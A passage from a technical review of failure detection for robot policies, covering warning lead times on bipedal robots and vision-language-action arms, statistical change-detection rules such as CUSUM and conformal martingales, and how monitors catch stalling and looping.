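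Slowing the robot gives the monitor more time. At 0.05 metres per second, the last 5 centimetres take one second, enough for four policy calls at the short interval. OSHA describes installations that slow the robot when a person enters an outer zone and stop it when the person comes closer. A failure monitor could similarly use two thresholds, slowing the robot at the lower one and stopping it at the higher one. The lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but each would delay the robot only slightly.

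A person takes much longer to respond. Akintoye and Harrow divide an operator's response into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding and acting, and cite an industry guideline of 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms. Every process safety time they estimated in the chemical plant they studied was far shorter, so they concluded that an alarm would not be an effective layer of protection. A stalled robot arm is much easier to understand than a distillation column, and someone who is already watching can press a stop button within seconds. But a remote operator who looks after several robots still has to go through all four steps. If the robot can stop safely first, the operator can take as long as needed.

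### When stopping causes the harm

Some robots cannot stop safely in the middle of a movement. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, and in the middle of a step it may be unable to stand still. In *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots*, Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle (2023) could cut the motor power when their robot began to fall only because a cable from an overhead frame caught it. Without a cable, the robot has to recover its balance or fall in a less damaging way. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a system that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and then switches to a protective movement.

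Stopping can also be the wrong response to a slipping object. If the arm freezes with the same grip force, the object keeps sliding, whereas a tighter grip or a quick move down to the table might save it. A hard stop can make the slip worse. When an arm brakes from 1 metre per second in 0.1 seconds, the object pushes sideways against the fingers with a force about equal to its weight. Cutting the power can also make the gripper drop the object if it needs power to stay closed.

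In both cases, the monitor has to indicate the kind of failure, because stopping the robot at every alarm would sometimes cause damage. Identifying the failure also uses some of the available warning time.

### Lead times measured on two-legged robots

Research on falling robots measures lead time directly, because a fall has a clear end and the experimenters know when they pushed the robot. It also compares abrupt faults with incipient ones, which grow gradually.

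Mungai and Grizzle (2023), in *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot*, simulated a standing robot that could move only forward and backward. An abrupt fault was a push of 0.075 seconds with a force of up to 320 newtons. An incipient fault was a weaker push, up to 46 newtons, that lasted a full second. They ran 400 trials of each kind, and half ended in a fall. Two detectors, trained separately for each kind of fault, reached these average lead times with no false alarms and no missed falls:

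| Detector | Abrupt push | Incipient push | One detector for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 0.46 s | 0.91 s | 0.50 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.48 s | 0.97 s | 0.65 s |

The gradual pushes gave about twice as much warning as the abrupt ones, but even the abrupt pushes left more than the 0.2 seconds that a recovery reflex needs, because a tall robot takes time to fall.

Mungai and Grizzle also tried identifying the type of push first and then using the matching detector. This raised the average lead time from 0.50 to 0.56 seconds in one case and from 0.65 to 0.70 seconds in another, compared with using one detector for both types. Recognizing an abrupt push took 0.07 seconds, which used up some of the gain. The result modestly supports treating fast and slow faults differently.

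The later work used Digit, a humanoid 1.6 meters tall. In simulation, Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle detected falls an average of 0.44 seconds after the push, with an average lead time of 1.52 seconds. Part of the increase in lead time over the planar robot may come from a different definition of a fall. Digit's fall was complete only when its center of mass had dropped below 10% of its starting height, whereas the planar robot had fallen once any part other than its feet touched the ground or its feet left the ground.

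An abrupt fault can lead to a slow failure. In one trial, a push of 224 newtons lasted less than a tenth of a second and slightly exceeded the roughly 207 newtons that Digit's balance controller can absorb. The detector reacted after 2.40 seconds, and the robot fell 2.95 seconds later, for a total of 5.35 seconds. In another trial, a gradual push led to a fall in 3.35 seconds. The time available depended on how far the push exceeded the controller's limit as well as how suddenly it came.

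In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) then ran the detector live, 40 times per second. In simulation, the alarm came on average 0.42 seconds after the push and 1.17 seconds before the fall, and each calculation took about 0.005 seconds. The lead time looks shorter than the earlier 1.52 seconds mainly because the complete system rounds down values above one second. It is still more than enough for a 0.2-second reflex. Switching the robot to a different balance controller when the alarm went off prevented 97% of the falls.

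On the real robot, the detector raised an alarm after 7 of the 14 pushes. The recovery controller took over after each alarm, so nobody could know whether the robot would otherwise have fallen, or how many of the alarms were false. Any monitor that triggers a successful response has this problem.

In these experiments, reducing false alarms shortened the warning time. With one version of the Digit detector, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the false-alarm rate from 27% to zero and shortened the lead time from 1.79 to 1.66 seconds. When Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed the simulated robot at 16 places on its body, the false-alarm rate rose to 8%. Further training brought it almost back to zero, but alarms came about 0.17 seconds later.

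### An early-warning signal inside OpenVLA

Few comparable measurements exist for learned manipulation policies. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for a warning signal in OpenVLA's internal activity. They ran the policy on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each, first with normal camera images and then with a black rectangle covering part of the view. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

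Mahato and Ren recorded the activity of one layer of the network at every step. The logging software used a simple rule to mark the time of each failure: when the robot gripped the wrong object, dropped an object, or failed to make progress, or at the time limit if none of these occurred. Mahato and Ren then trained a linear classifier to separate the last 20 steps before a failure from much earlier steps, and tested it on the last 15 steps, which span 0.75 seconds at 20 steps per second.

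Within failed rollouts, the best classifier had an AUROC of 97.2%, so it nearly always gave a step shortly before the failure a higher score than an earlier one. A comparison method measured how much the actions changed when the image shifted slightly, and its AUROC was 49.6%, no better than guessing. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the classifier's AUROC fell to 68.9%.

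Mahato and Ren describe the 97.2% result as showing that the steps can be separated in hindsight. They point out that the training and test rollouts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier may have recognized familiar situations. The result is therefore not evidence that the monitor can predict new failures.

The failure times are also a problem because nobody checked them by hand. The software logs a lack of progress when the robot has barely moved closer to its target over 25 steps. The 15 steps before the logged time are therefore already part of the stall, so a classifier that recognizes them is detecting a stall in progress rather than predicting one.

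The classifier also gave many warnings, averaging 3.32 separate warnings per rollout with normal images and more in the other versions. Some may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of the 100 rollouts with normal images in the main experiment. But the threshold was the 95th percentile of single-step scores, not of each rollout's peak score as in conformal calibration, so a rollout of several hundred steps can easily trigger several warnings.

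An appendix to the paper shows that a lead time can be misleading without a false-alarm rate. Mahato and Ren tested six monitors on the partly covered images, with the robot pausing during each warning. The two best, with AUROCs of about 81%, had lead times of 164 and 182 steps, or 8 to 9 seconds. The other four, with AUROCs of 56 to 61%, appeared to give about twice as much warning, with lead times of 335 to 430 steps, or 17 to 22 seconds. A monitor that raises alarms almost at random will often raise one early in the rollout, and if the rollout later fails, that alarm counts as a very early warning.

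### Why a detection time is not a lead time

Detection time, the time from the start of a rollout to the alarm, has a similar weakness, and it is measured without reference to the failure. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm 6 seconds into two rollouts. In the first, the robot drops a bottle at 7 seconds, so the lead time is 1 second. In the second, the robot hits a shelf at 5 seconds, so the lead time is −1 second. The detection time is 6 seconds in both. Dividing it by the length of the rollout, as some papers do, doesn't fix this.

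Average detection times can also be misleading. If one monitor catches only failures that happen early in a task, and a second catches those same failures at the same moments plus some later ones, the second is better but looks slower because its average detection time is later. Comparing the average alarm time with the average onset time, as Ma and colleagues do, can hide late alarms. If half the alarms come 5 seconds before onset and half come 3 seconds after, the average alarm is 1 second early.

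Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, avoid this by checking each failed rollout separately. An annotator marks when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that someone should intervene, and an alarm counts only if it comes by then. They trained their detector only on the steps before that moment and set its threshold to limit both false alarms and failures without an early alarm. On tasks outside the calibration set, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86% of the runs for which they could set such a threshold, compared with at most 21% for the competing methods.

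Their rule still gives full credit to an alarm at the last moment before the mistake, because it leaves out the time the robot needs to respond. If a stop takes 0.2 seconds and the collision happens at 8.0 seconds, only alarms before 7.8 seconds are useful. Counting only the useful alarms requires annotating when the harm occurred as well as when the failure began.

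## Why does one reading reveal a large jump but miss a small lasting change?

A failure score fluctuates even when the robot is working well. A large jump stands out from these fluctuations in a single reading, but a small change does not. If the small change lasts, it shifts every later reading in the same direction, while the random fluctuations partly cancel out. Suppose normal scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a failure raises them by 0.5. After n steps, the failure has added 0.5 × n to the sum of the scores, while the random fluctuations in the sum have a typical size of √n. The failure's contribution is half the size of the fluctuations after one step, 2.5 times their size after 25 steps and 4.5 times after 80.

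Statisticians worked out how to use this for factories, where an inspector measures one part after another and must decide whether the machine has gone out of adjustment. Their decision rules, called control charts, use the same instantaneous and accumulated scores that robot monitors use today.

### Three rules from the factory

In the formulas below, x(t) is the score at step t, scaled so that normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

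The Shewhart rule uses only the current reading and raises an alarm when x(t) > c. Factory charts usually use c = 3 and detect changes in both directions.

The exponential average gives recent readings the most weight:

z(t) = λ·x(t) + (1 − λ)·z(t−1)

An exponentially weighted moving average with λ = 0.2 gives the newest reading a weight of 0.2, which falls by about half in three steps. Ma and colleagues use the same average in their combined signal. If the readings are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average settles to a standard deviation of √(λ/(2 − λ)), which is one third here. A lasting shift of 0.5 therefore eventually moves the average by 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for a single reading. A one-step spike of 5 is 5 standard deviations in a single reading, but it raises the average by only 0.2 × 5 = 1, or 3 standard deviations.

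The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess over an allowance k:

W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + x(t) − k)

It raises an alarm when W(t) exceeds a threshold h. Normal readings average less than k, so W tends to fall back toward zero, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook on quality control, works through 15 simulated measurements whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. None of the later measurements is more than 2.1 standard deviations above normal, so the Shewhart rule never raises an alarm. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 rises from 0.14 just before the change to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91 after it, and raises an alarm at the fifth of these measurements.

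The usual way to compare such rules is the average run length, the average number of steps until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. The chapter calculates it for lasting shifts of different sizes:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, c = 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Exponential average, λ = 0.2 | Exponential average, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
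| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.69 | 1.46 | 1.10 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in about a quarter of the time the Shewhart rule takes, but the Shewhart rule becomes faster somewhere between 2 and 3 standard deviations. The exponential average with λ = 0.4 is the fairest comparison with the Shewhart rule because both have the same average time to a false alarm. The exponential average detects small shifts much faster than the Shewhart rule and large ones only slightly more slowly.

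All these shifts are permanent. A spike of 5 that lasts one step triggers the Shewhart rule about 98% of the time, the average with λ = 0.4 about 85%, and the average with λ = 0.2 about half.

A false alarm every 370 steps is also too frequent for most robots. If each rollout has 100 steps, the Shewhart rule in the table would raise a false alarm in about 24% of successful rollouts.

### A rollout of 100 steps

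For a robot, fixing the false-alarm rate per rollout is more useful. Suppose a rollout has 100 steps, the scores at different steps are independent, and normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The monitor is allowed to raise a false alarm in 5% of successful rollouts. A failure begins after step 20, leaving 80 steps to detect it.

For a single reading, all 100 normal scores must stay below the threshold in 95% of rollouts. The chance of crossing at any one step must therefore be about 0.05%, which gives a threshold of 3.28.

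We can find the threshold for a plain running sum by symmetry. Once the sum of normal scores reaches a level b, it is equally likely to end above or below b, so the chance of ever reaching b is about twice the chance of ending above it. After 100 steps the sum has a standard deviation of 10, so a 5% false-alarm rate gives b = 1.96 × 10 = 19.6. This calculation treats the sum as a continuous curve. With separate steps, the false-alarm rate at 19.6 is about 4.4%, and a threshold of about 19.0 gives 5%.

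For a CUSUM with k = 0.25, a standard approximation gives a threshold of about 9.5. The three rules then compare as follows:

| Change after step 20 | Single reading, threshold 3.28 | Running sum, threshold 19.6 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, threshold 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shift of 0.5 | Alarm in 19% of rollouts | Alarm in 98%, after about 39 steps | Alarm in 97%, after about 35 steps |
| Lasting shift of 5 | Alarm at the first step in 96% | Alarm after 4 or 5 steps | Alarm after 2 or 3 steps |
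| Spike of 5 for one step | Alarm at that step in 96% | Alarm at that step in under 0.1% | Alarm at that step in about 5% |

With the single reading, 80 normal steps would trigger an alarm in 4% of rollouts, and a lasting shift of 0.5 raises that by only 15 percentage points. A spike adds 5 points to the plain sum, and they stay there for the rest of the rollout. By the end, about 13% of the rollouts with a spike have had an alarm, but nearly all of these alarms come well after the spike.

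Many gradual failures raise the score little by little instead of shifting it once. The running sum detects a slow rise sooner, but the single reading can detect a gradual rise sooner if it is steep enough. If the mean rises by 0.05 per step, the sum typically crosses its threshold after about 28 steps and the single reading after about 36. If it rises by 0.5 per step, the sum takes about 9 steps and the single reading about 6.

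An engineer can also use both rules and split the allowed false alarms between them. According to the textbook chapter, factories often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together. If each rule may cause false alarms in 2.5% of rollouts, the single-reading threshold rises from 3.28 to 3.48 and the CUSUM threshold from 9.5 to about 10.8. In this example, each rule then performs only slightly worse. The single reading catches the spike in 94% of rollouts instead of 96%, and the CUSUM takes about 40 steps instead of 35 to detect the small shift.

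### Delay is threshold divided by excess

The delays of the accumulated scores follow a simple rule:

delay ≈ threshold ÷ (shift − allowance)

The plain sum has no allowance, so its delay is 19.6 ÷ 0.5 = 39 steps for the small shift and 19.6 ÷ 5 = 3.9 steps for the large one. The CUSUM's delays are 9.5 ÷ 0.25 = 38 steps and 9.5 ÷ 4.75 = 2 steps. The rule leaves out random fluctuations and the score's restriction to crossing at whole steps. It fails when the shift equals the allowance, because it then predicts no alarm. The textbook CUSUM with k = 0.5 still detects a shift of 0.5 after 38 steps on average, because fluctuations alone eventually carry the score over the threshold.

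An accumulated score needs a high threshold because the sum of many normal readings can move far from zero. After a large jump, the sum still has to reach that threshold, even though the first reading already gave strong evidence. A 39-step delay lasts about 10 seconds if the policy is called every 0.25 seconds, or 31 seconds if it is called every 0.8 seconds. That may be soon enough for an arm that has stalled harmlessly, but not for one approaching a shelf.

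A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 readings, too little to see in a plot of the data. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but caused a false alarm at reading 112.

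The allowance determines which shifts the CUSUM detects best. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half the size of the shift that the engineer wants to detect. This comes from the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation fits a reading than another. For a Gaussian score and a shift of size m, the ratio is

log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] = m·(x − m/2),

where f₀ is the distribution of normal scores and f₁ the distribution after the shift. A reading above m/2 is evidence for the shift, and a reading below m/2 is evidence against it. Adding up these log-likelihood ratios, with a reset at zero, gives a CUSUM with k = m/2, apart from a constant factor. A smaller allowance suits smaller shifts, but it requires a higher threshold, which slows the response to large ones.

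### What the reset adds

A plain running sum includes every past reading. If the first 20 normal readings happen to add up to −5, a later shift of 0.5 needs 10 extra steps to offset that total. The CUSUM never falls below zero, so a run of unusually low scores can't delay detection in this way. An exponential average reduces the delay by giving old readings less and less weight.

The reset also helps more as the monitoring period gets longer, because the threshold of a plain sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the threshold of a CUSUM grows roughly with the logarithm. For rollouts of 1,000 steps, the plain sum needs a threshold of 62 and takes 124 steps to detect a shift of 0.5. The CUSUM needs a threshold of about 14.4 and takes about 54 steps. For rollouts of 100 steps, the delays are 39 and 35 steps respectively, so the reset makes little difference in a short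 rollout if the normal mean is zero.

Some robot failures are present from the first step, such as when someone knocked the camera before the rollout. A CUSUM can detect these faster if it starts at h/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, this head start shortens the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 steps, while the average time to a false alarm drops only from 465 to 430 steps.

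The CUSUM is also optimal in a precise sense. In 1971, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, Gary Lorden showed that it minimizes the worst-case average delay when false alarms are very rare. The worst case covers both the moment of the change and the readings before it. George Moustakides later proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for any average time to a false alarm. The result assumes that

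- the readings are independent;
- all readings before the change have one known distribution, and all readings after it have another;
- the change is permanent.

Xie and colleagues explain that, for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart rule has the highest chance of detecting a change at the very step when it occurs. This supports the common practice of using current readings to detect sudden failures and accumulated evidence to detect slow ones, as long as "sudden" and "slow" describe how the score changes. Past readings add a great deal if there is time to wait, but under these assumptions they add nothing if only an immediate alarm can prevent the harm.

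Some changes fall between these cases because they last for a limited time, such as a slip that continues for ten steps before the object falls. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that the classical criteria may not suit such changes, because an alarm after the change has ended can come too late to be useful.

The theory also gives a lower limit for the delay. When false alarms are very rare, no rule can do better than approximately

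delay ≈ log(average run length to a false alarm) ÷ D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per reading after the change. For a Gaussian shift of size m, D = m²/2. A shift of 5 therefore provides 100 times as much evidence per step as a shift of 0.5. For the CUSUM in the worked example, the formula predicts a delay of about 59 steps for the small shift, while the actual delay is about 35. At ordinary false-alarm rates, it is better for comparing shifts than for predicting delays.

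### Without a known score distribution

The thresholds in the worked example depend on the scores having a Gaussian distribution. Engineers rarely know the distribution of a robot's failure score, and a distance in a network's feature space may take extreme values much more often than a Gaussian variable would.

Conformal p-values avoid this problem by using ranks. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define the p-value of a new score as

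p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) ÷ (number of calibration scores + 1).

If the new score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the scores' distribution.

The guarantee applies to a single test, but a monitor tests at every step. Raising an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.05 would produce up to five false alarms on average in 100 normal steps. One remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the 100 steps, which lowers the alarm threshold to p ≤ 0.0005. But with 50 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.0005 takes 1,999 scores. Calibrating on the highest score of each rollout, as in the first section, needs only 19 successful rollouts for a 5% target.

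A conformal martingale combines successive p-values instead of testing each one separately. It works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets at every step that the next p-value will be small. Each p-value multiplies the capital by some factor. One simulation in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses the factor 0.15 × p^(−0.85), so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to 27% of its previous value.

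Here each p-value comes from ranking a reading among all the readings so far, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factor then averages exactly 1, so the game is fair and the capital is a martingale. If the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 20, or 5%, however long the monitor runs.

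The game is fair on average because a few large wins make up for many losses, so a typical gambler loses steadily while nothing changes. With the factor above, the capital after 100 normal steps is typically around 10⁻⁴⁵, and the winnings after a failure must make up for that loss before the alarm can sound. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this can cause long delays even when the bet suits the change perfectly. In their example, the delay is at least about 9% of the number of normal steps before the change, once that number is large.

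Their solution is similar to the CUSUM's reset. A new gambler starts at every step with a capital of 1, and the monitor combines all the gamblers' results, using weights that keep the overall false-alarm probability below the target. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, these restarts shortened the typical delay by a factor of about 350 when the shift came at the latest point tested. In 1,000 simulated streams of 2,000 normal readings, the method raised a false alarm in 0.1%, against a target of 5%. It is therefore very cautious over periods of this length, which makes it somewhat less sensitive.

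Earlier conformal versions of the CUSUM already had a form of reset, but they could still be slow if the bet did not suit the change. For example, a gambler who bets on high scores gains nothing when a failure makes the scores cluster in the middle. The full method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas learns what to bet on from a histogram of recent ranks. They prove that its delay approaches the lower limit given above, even though it isn't given either distribution. They used a simpler version with a fixed bet in their simulations, so the simulations don't show how well the learning works in practice.

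The method can limit false alarms either over an unlimited period or through the average run length. Setting the average run length also guarantees that the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m divided by that length. An average run length of 2,000 would therefore keep the chance of a false alarm during a 100-step rollout at or below 5%.

The proof of fast detection requires a long normal period before the change. If a robot has 20 normal readings and then 80 failing ones, the failing readings soon outnumber the normal ones, and each new failing reading looks ordinary. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that a method that knows nothing else about the normal distribution and has a limited false-alarm probability cannot reliably detect every possible change after a fixed number of normal readings. Stored scores from successful rollouts could provide the missing history if they are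 exchangeable with the normal scores of the new rollout.

Turning an image or an action chunk into a single score usually discards some of the evidence, and adding up scores over time cannot recover it. If a failure leaves the score's distribution unchanged, more readings do not help detect it.

### Why robot scores break the assumptions

Successive readings from a robot are usually similar, because the camera sees nearly the same scene and successive action chunks overlap. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) notes that control charts designed for independent readings can be seriously misleading when the readings are correlated.

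Suppose that in the worked example, neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 for each additional step between them. Fluctuations then last for several steps instead of canceling quickly, so the standard deviation of the sum after 100 steps rises from 10 to about 29. With the old threshold of 19.6, the running sum would raise a false alarm in roughly 40% of successful rollouts. The single-reading threshold of 3.28 would raise one in slightly fewer than 5%, because high readings now come in clusters.

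Calibrating on whole rollouts corrects the false-alarm rate but raises the threshold for the sum to about 55. A lasting shift of 0.5 adds only 40 to the sum over the remaining 80 steps, so the monitor now misses it more than half the time.

Another option is to subtract the part of each reading that the previous one predicts, here x(t) − 0.8·x(t−1). The remainders are independent, and Polunchenko and Raghavan explain that the CUSUM is again optimal if the correlation stays the same and the change adds a constant to them. This makes the threshold valid but can't restore the lost evidence. A lasting shift of 0.5 in the score becomes a shift of 0.1 in the remainders, whose standard deviation is 0.6. The shift is then 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.5, so each step provides one ninth of the evidence. If the score suddenly jumps by 5, the first remainder contains the whole jump, which is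 more than 8 standard deviations. Correlation therefore makes small lasting changes harder to detect and can make sudden jumps easier to detect.

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) apply their martingale across rollouts rather than within them because of this correlation. They point out that several unusual readings from one rollout may be no more informative than a single one. Their method takes one image from each rollout and uses a small network to distinguish it from an older image. If conditions have not changed, the network is right half the time. Each correct answer multiplies the capital by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100, which takes at least 13 rollouts.

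They tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway as evening turned to night. The alarm came after 14.5 rollouts on average, compared with 161 for a standard conformal martingale, which also missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. In a second test, a real floating robot had to dock with a target, and they covered a little more of the target after every rollout. The alarm came at rollout 21, and the robot first failed at rollout 30. The method is useful for detecting slow changes such as a deteriorating sensor, but it can't stop a failure in the current rollout.

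Normal scores also vary with the phase of the task. If they are 0.5 higher during a grasp that lasts 40 steps, the grasp alone adds 20 to a running sum, enough to cross the threshold of 19.6. A single reading is much less sensitive to such a small difference.

Finally, a rollout may be too short for a small shift to be detected. The classical theory describes a stream that continues until the alarm, and measures false alarms by the average run length. A robot that has 30 seconds for a task and calls its policy every 0.8 seconds produces only 37 or 38 readings. The CUSUM in the worked example needs about 35 readings to detect a shift of 0.5, even with independent scores, so the failure would have to begin almost immediately to trigger the alarm before the time limit.

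## How can a monitor detect stalling, looping and drift?

To detect stalling or looping, a monitor needs the history of the robot's movements, such as how long the arm has stayed still or how often it has repeated a movement without the object moving. Each action can be normal in these failures. For the first half second, a stalled arm looks like one that has paused to close its fingers, and a missed grasp that the robot will repeat until the time limit looks like one that it will correct on the next try. A growing pose error is harder to detect because even the history of the arm's own movements may look normal.

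Pauses and retries in a policy's successful rollouts limit how early a monitor can report a failure without raising many false alarms. Suppose successful rollouts contain pauses of up to 2 seconds and up to two retries of a grasp, with 4 seconds per attempt. A monitor can't report a stall from stillness alone until more than 2 seconds have passed, or a loop from repetition alone until the robot starts a fourth attempt, after 12 seconds. It can be faster only if it detects another sign of failure, such as one in the policy's internal features.

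### What a running sum, a window and a CUSUM remember

Suppose a score is 0.1 at every normal policy call and 0.6 at every call where something is wrong. During a stall, every call scores 0.6. In a loop, the arm might repeatedly approach a cup, close its fingers beside it and back off. If each cycle takes ten calls, only the two around the missed grasp score 0.6. A successful rollout can also contain harmless pauses, such as one lasting three calls and another, 20 calls later, lasting two.

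The running sum and the windows raise an alarm when their total exceeds its normal value by more than 2.4. The CUSUM has an allowance of 0.3 and a threshold of 1.4, so it rises by 0.3 with each high reading and falls by 0.2 with each normal one. With these settings, every rule detects the stall at the same call.

| Memory | Stall | Loop | Two harmless pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | Alarm at the 5th call | Alarm at the 3rd attempt | False alarm |
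| Sum over the last 10 calls | Alarm at the 5th call | No alarm | No alarm |
| Sum over the last 30 calls | Alarm at the 5th call | Alarm at the 3rd attempt | False alarm |
| CUSUM | Alarm at the 5th call | No alarm | No alarm |

The CUSUM misses the loop because the eight normal calls bring it back to zero before the next missed grasp. The reset that helps it detect a lasting shift can make it miss an intermittent failure. A monitor needs a memory spanning several attempts to catch the loop, but that memory also adds up unrelated hesitations in a good rollout. If the robot calls its policy every 0.8 seconds, 30 calls cover 24 seconds.

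A policy can also stall or loop with complete confidence, and a score that measures only its uncertainty then has nothing to add up.

### Running sums and learned memory

*SAFE* tests a running sum and a learned memory on the same internal features of a VLA. Its running-sum version computes

s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where e₁ to e_t are the feature vectors so far, g is a small network, and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the sum toward t in failed rollouts and toward 0 in successful ones. Every term is positive, so the score can never fall, even if the robot recovers. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a hidden state that it updates at every call. The LSTM learns what to keep and what to forget, and its score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall again.

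Both versions learn only from whether each rollout succeeded. The researchers tested them on tasks left out of training, using two simulated benchmarks and a real Franka arm with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed from successful rollouts on the left-out tasks. In LIBERO, successful rollouts end early while failed ones run to the time limit, so a score could separate them just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers compared scores at an equal length for each task.

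| Policy and setting | Running sum | LSTM | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 80.4% | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.3% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 84.8% | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 64.2% | 58.7% | 60.3% |

The OpenVLA row is the most informative about stalling, because OpenVLA mostly failed by freezing or shaking around one pose, much as in Ma and colleagues' tests. The running sum beat the best competing method on OpenVLA by four points, but its result varied by more than five points depending on which tasks were randomly left out. On the real arm, the running sum scored 86.8% on familiar tasks and more than 20 points lower on new ones.

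In two illustrated failures on the real arm, the alarm came after the policy froze in one and after an object slipped from the gripper in the other. In two successful rollouts, the running sum stopped rising once the robot finished the task. A running sum should behave this way, but four examples are too few to estimate a detection rate for stalls or slips.

The researchers also compared alarm times with human judgment by having people watch the recordings and mark when they would have taken over. For a freeze, people placed the mark a few seconds after the policy got stuck, because it might still have recovered. For repeated grasps, they waited for a few retries. If a rollout looked fine but ran out of time, they marked its end. The running sum often raised its alarm earlier than these marks, but an alarm 2 seconds into a freeze also counts as early if the person waited 3 seconds before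 marking it.

Some alarms came too early to reflect any history. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, the running sum flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when it contained a single term and no stall or loop could have occurred. The detector may have been responding to a task or starting layout on which the policy often fails. That is useful, but it is a different ability from detecting that an arm has stopped.

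Park and colleagues got a worse result for the running sum's timing. They had the model GPT-5.2 mark the first irreversible mistake or clearly unrecoverable behavior in each failed video. Four people who checked 76 of these rollouts agreed with the marks in 90.7% of their ratings. In three of four comparisons, *SAFE*'s running sum raised its alarms late on average. The worst delay, for OpenVLA on new tasks, was 27% of the rollout's length, or about 8 seconds in a 30-second rollout. These marks place the onset of failure earlier than *SAFE*'s own evaluation did, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Park and colleagues attribute the late alarms to the sum itself, because its training target keeps growing and so favors high scores late in the rollout.

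The Hide-and-Seek paper also objects that *SAFE* trains its detector to treat every moment of a failed rollout as failing, including the normal approach before the robot missed the object. The Hide-and-Seek detector uses the same success-or-failure labels differently. Training raises the highest score of a failed rollout above the highest score of a successful one. It also finds the step where a failed rollout's score jumps most, and raises the average score after that step above the average before it.

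Hide-and-Seek uses an LSTM on features averaged over short blocks of steps. When Park and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a network that had no memory beyond the current block, balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 85.2% to 75.7% on familiar tasks and from 83.4% to 77.2% on new ones. On π0, it fell from about 89% to 74%, averaged over familiar and new tasks. Two other kinds of network with memory also did better than the one without. The gap on OpenVLA's new tasks is the weakest evidence, because the memoryless network's results there varied by about six points between runs.

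The labels mattered at least as much as the memory. When Park and colleagues gave every moment of a failed rollout the same label and left the rest of the setup unchanged, accuracy fell by about 19 points on both policies. In their tests, *SAFE*'s LSTM, which has memory but uses uniform labels, reached 68.6% on OpenVLA's new tasks, compared with 77.5% for the running sum. A hidden state can learn to measure how long an arm has been still, but the training labels have to mark which moments count as failing.

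For the failures it caught, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the marked onset by an average of 2 to 8% of the rollout's length. Averaging over blocks of steps adds little delay. The best block lengths were four steps for OpenVLA and eight for π0, or 0.2 and 0.4 seconds at 20 steps per second. The π0 block is as long as the policy's replanning interval.

The eight simulated failures that Park and colleagues plot include arms that stop after a missed grasp, get stuck after hitting a mug, or wander off after an object slips. None of the eight is a loop of repeated grasps. The training method also looks for the sharpest jump in the score, and a pose error that grows slowly and evenly may not produce a clear one.

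### Windows that combine novelty and indecision

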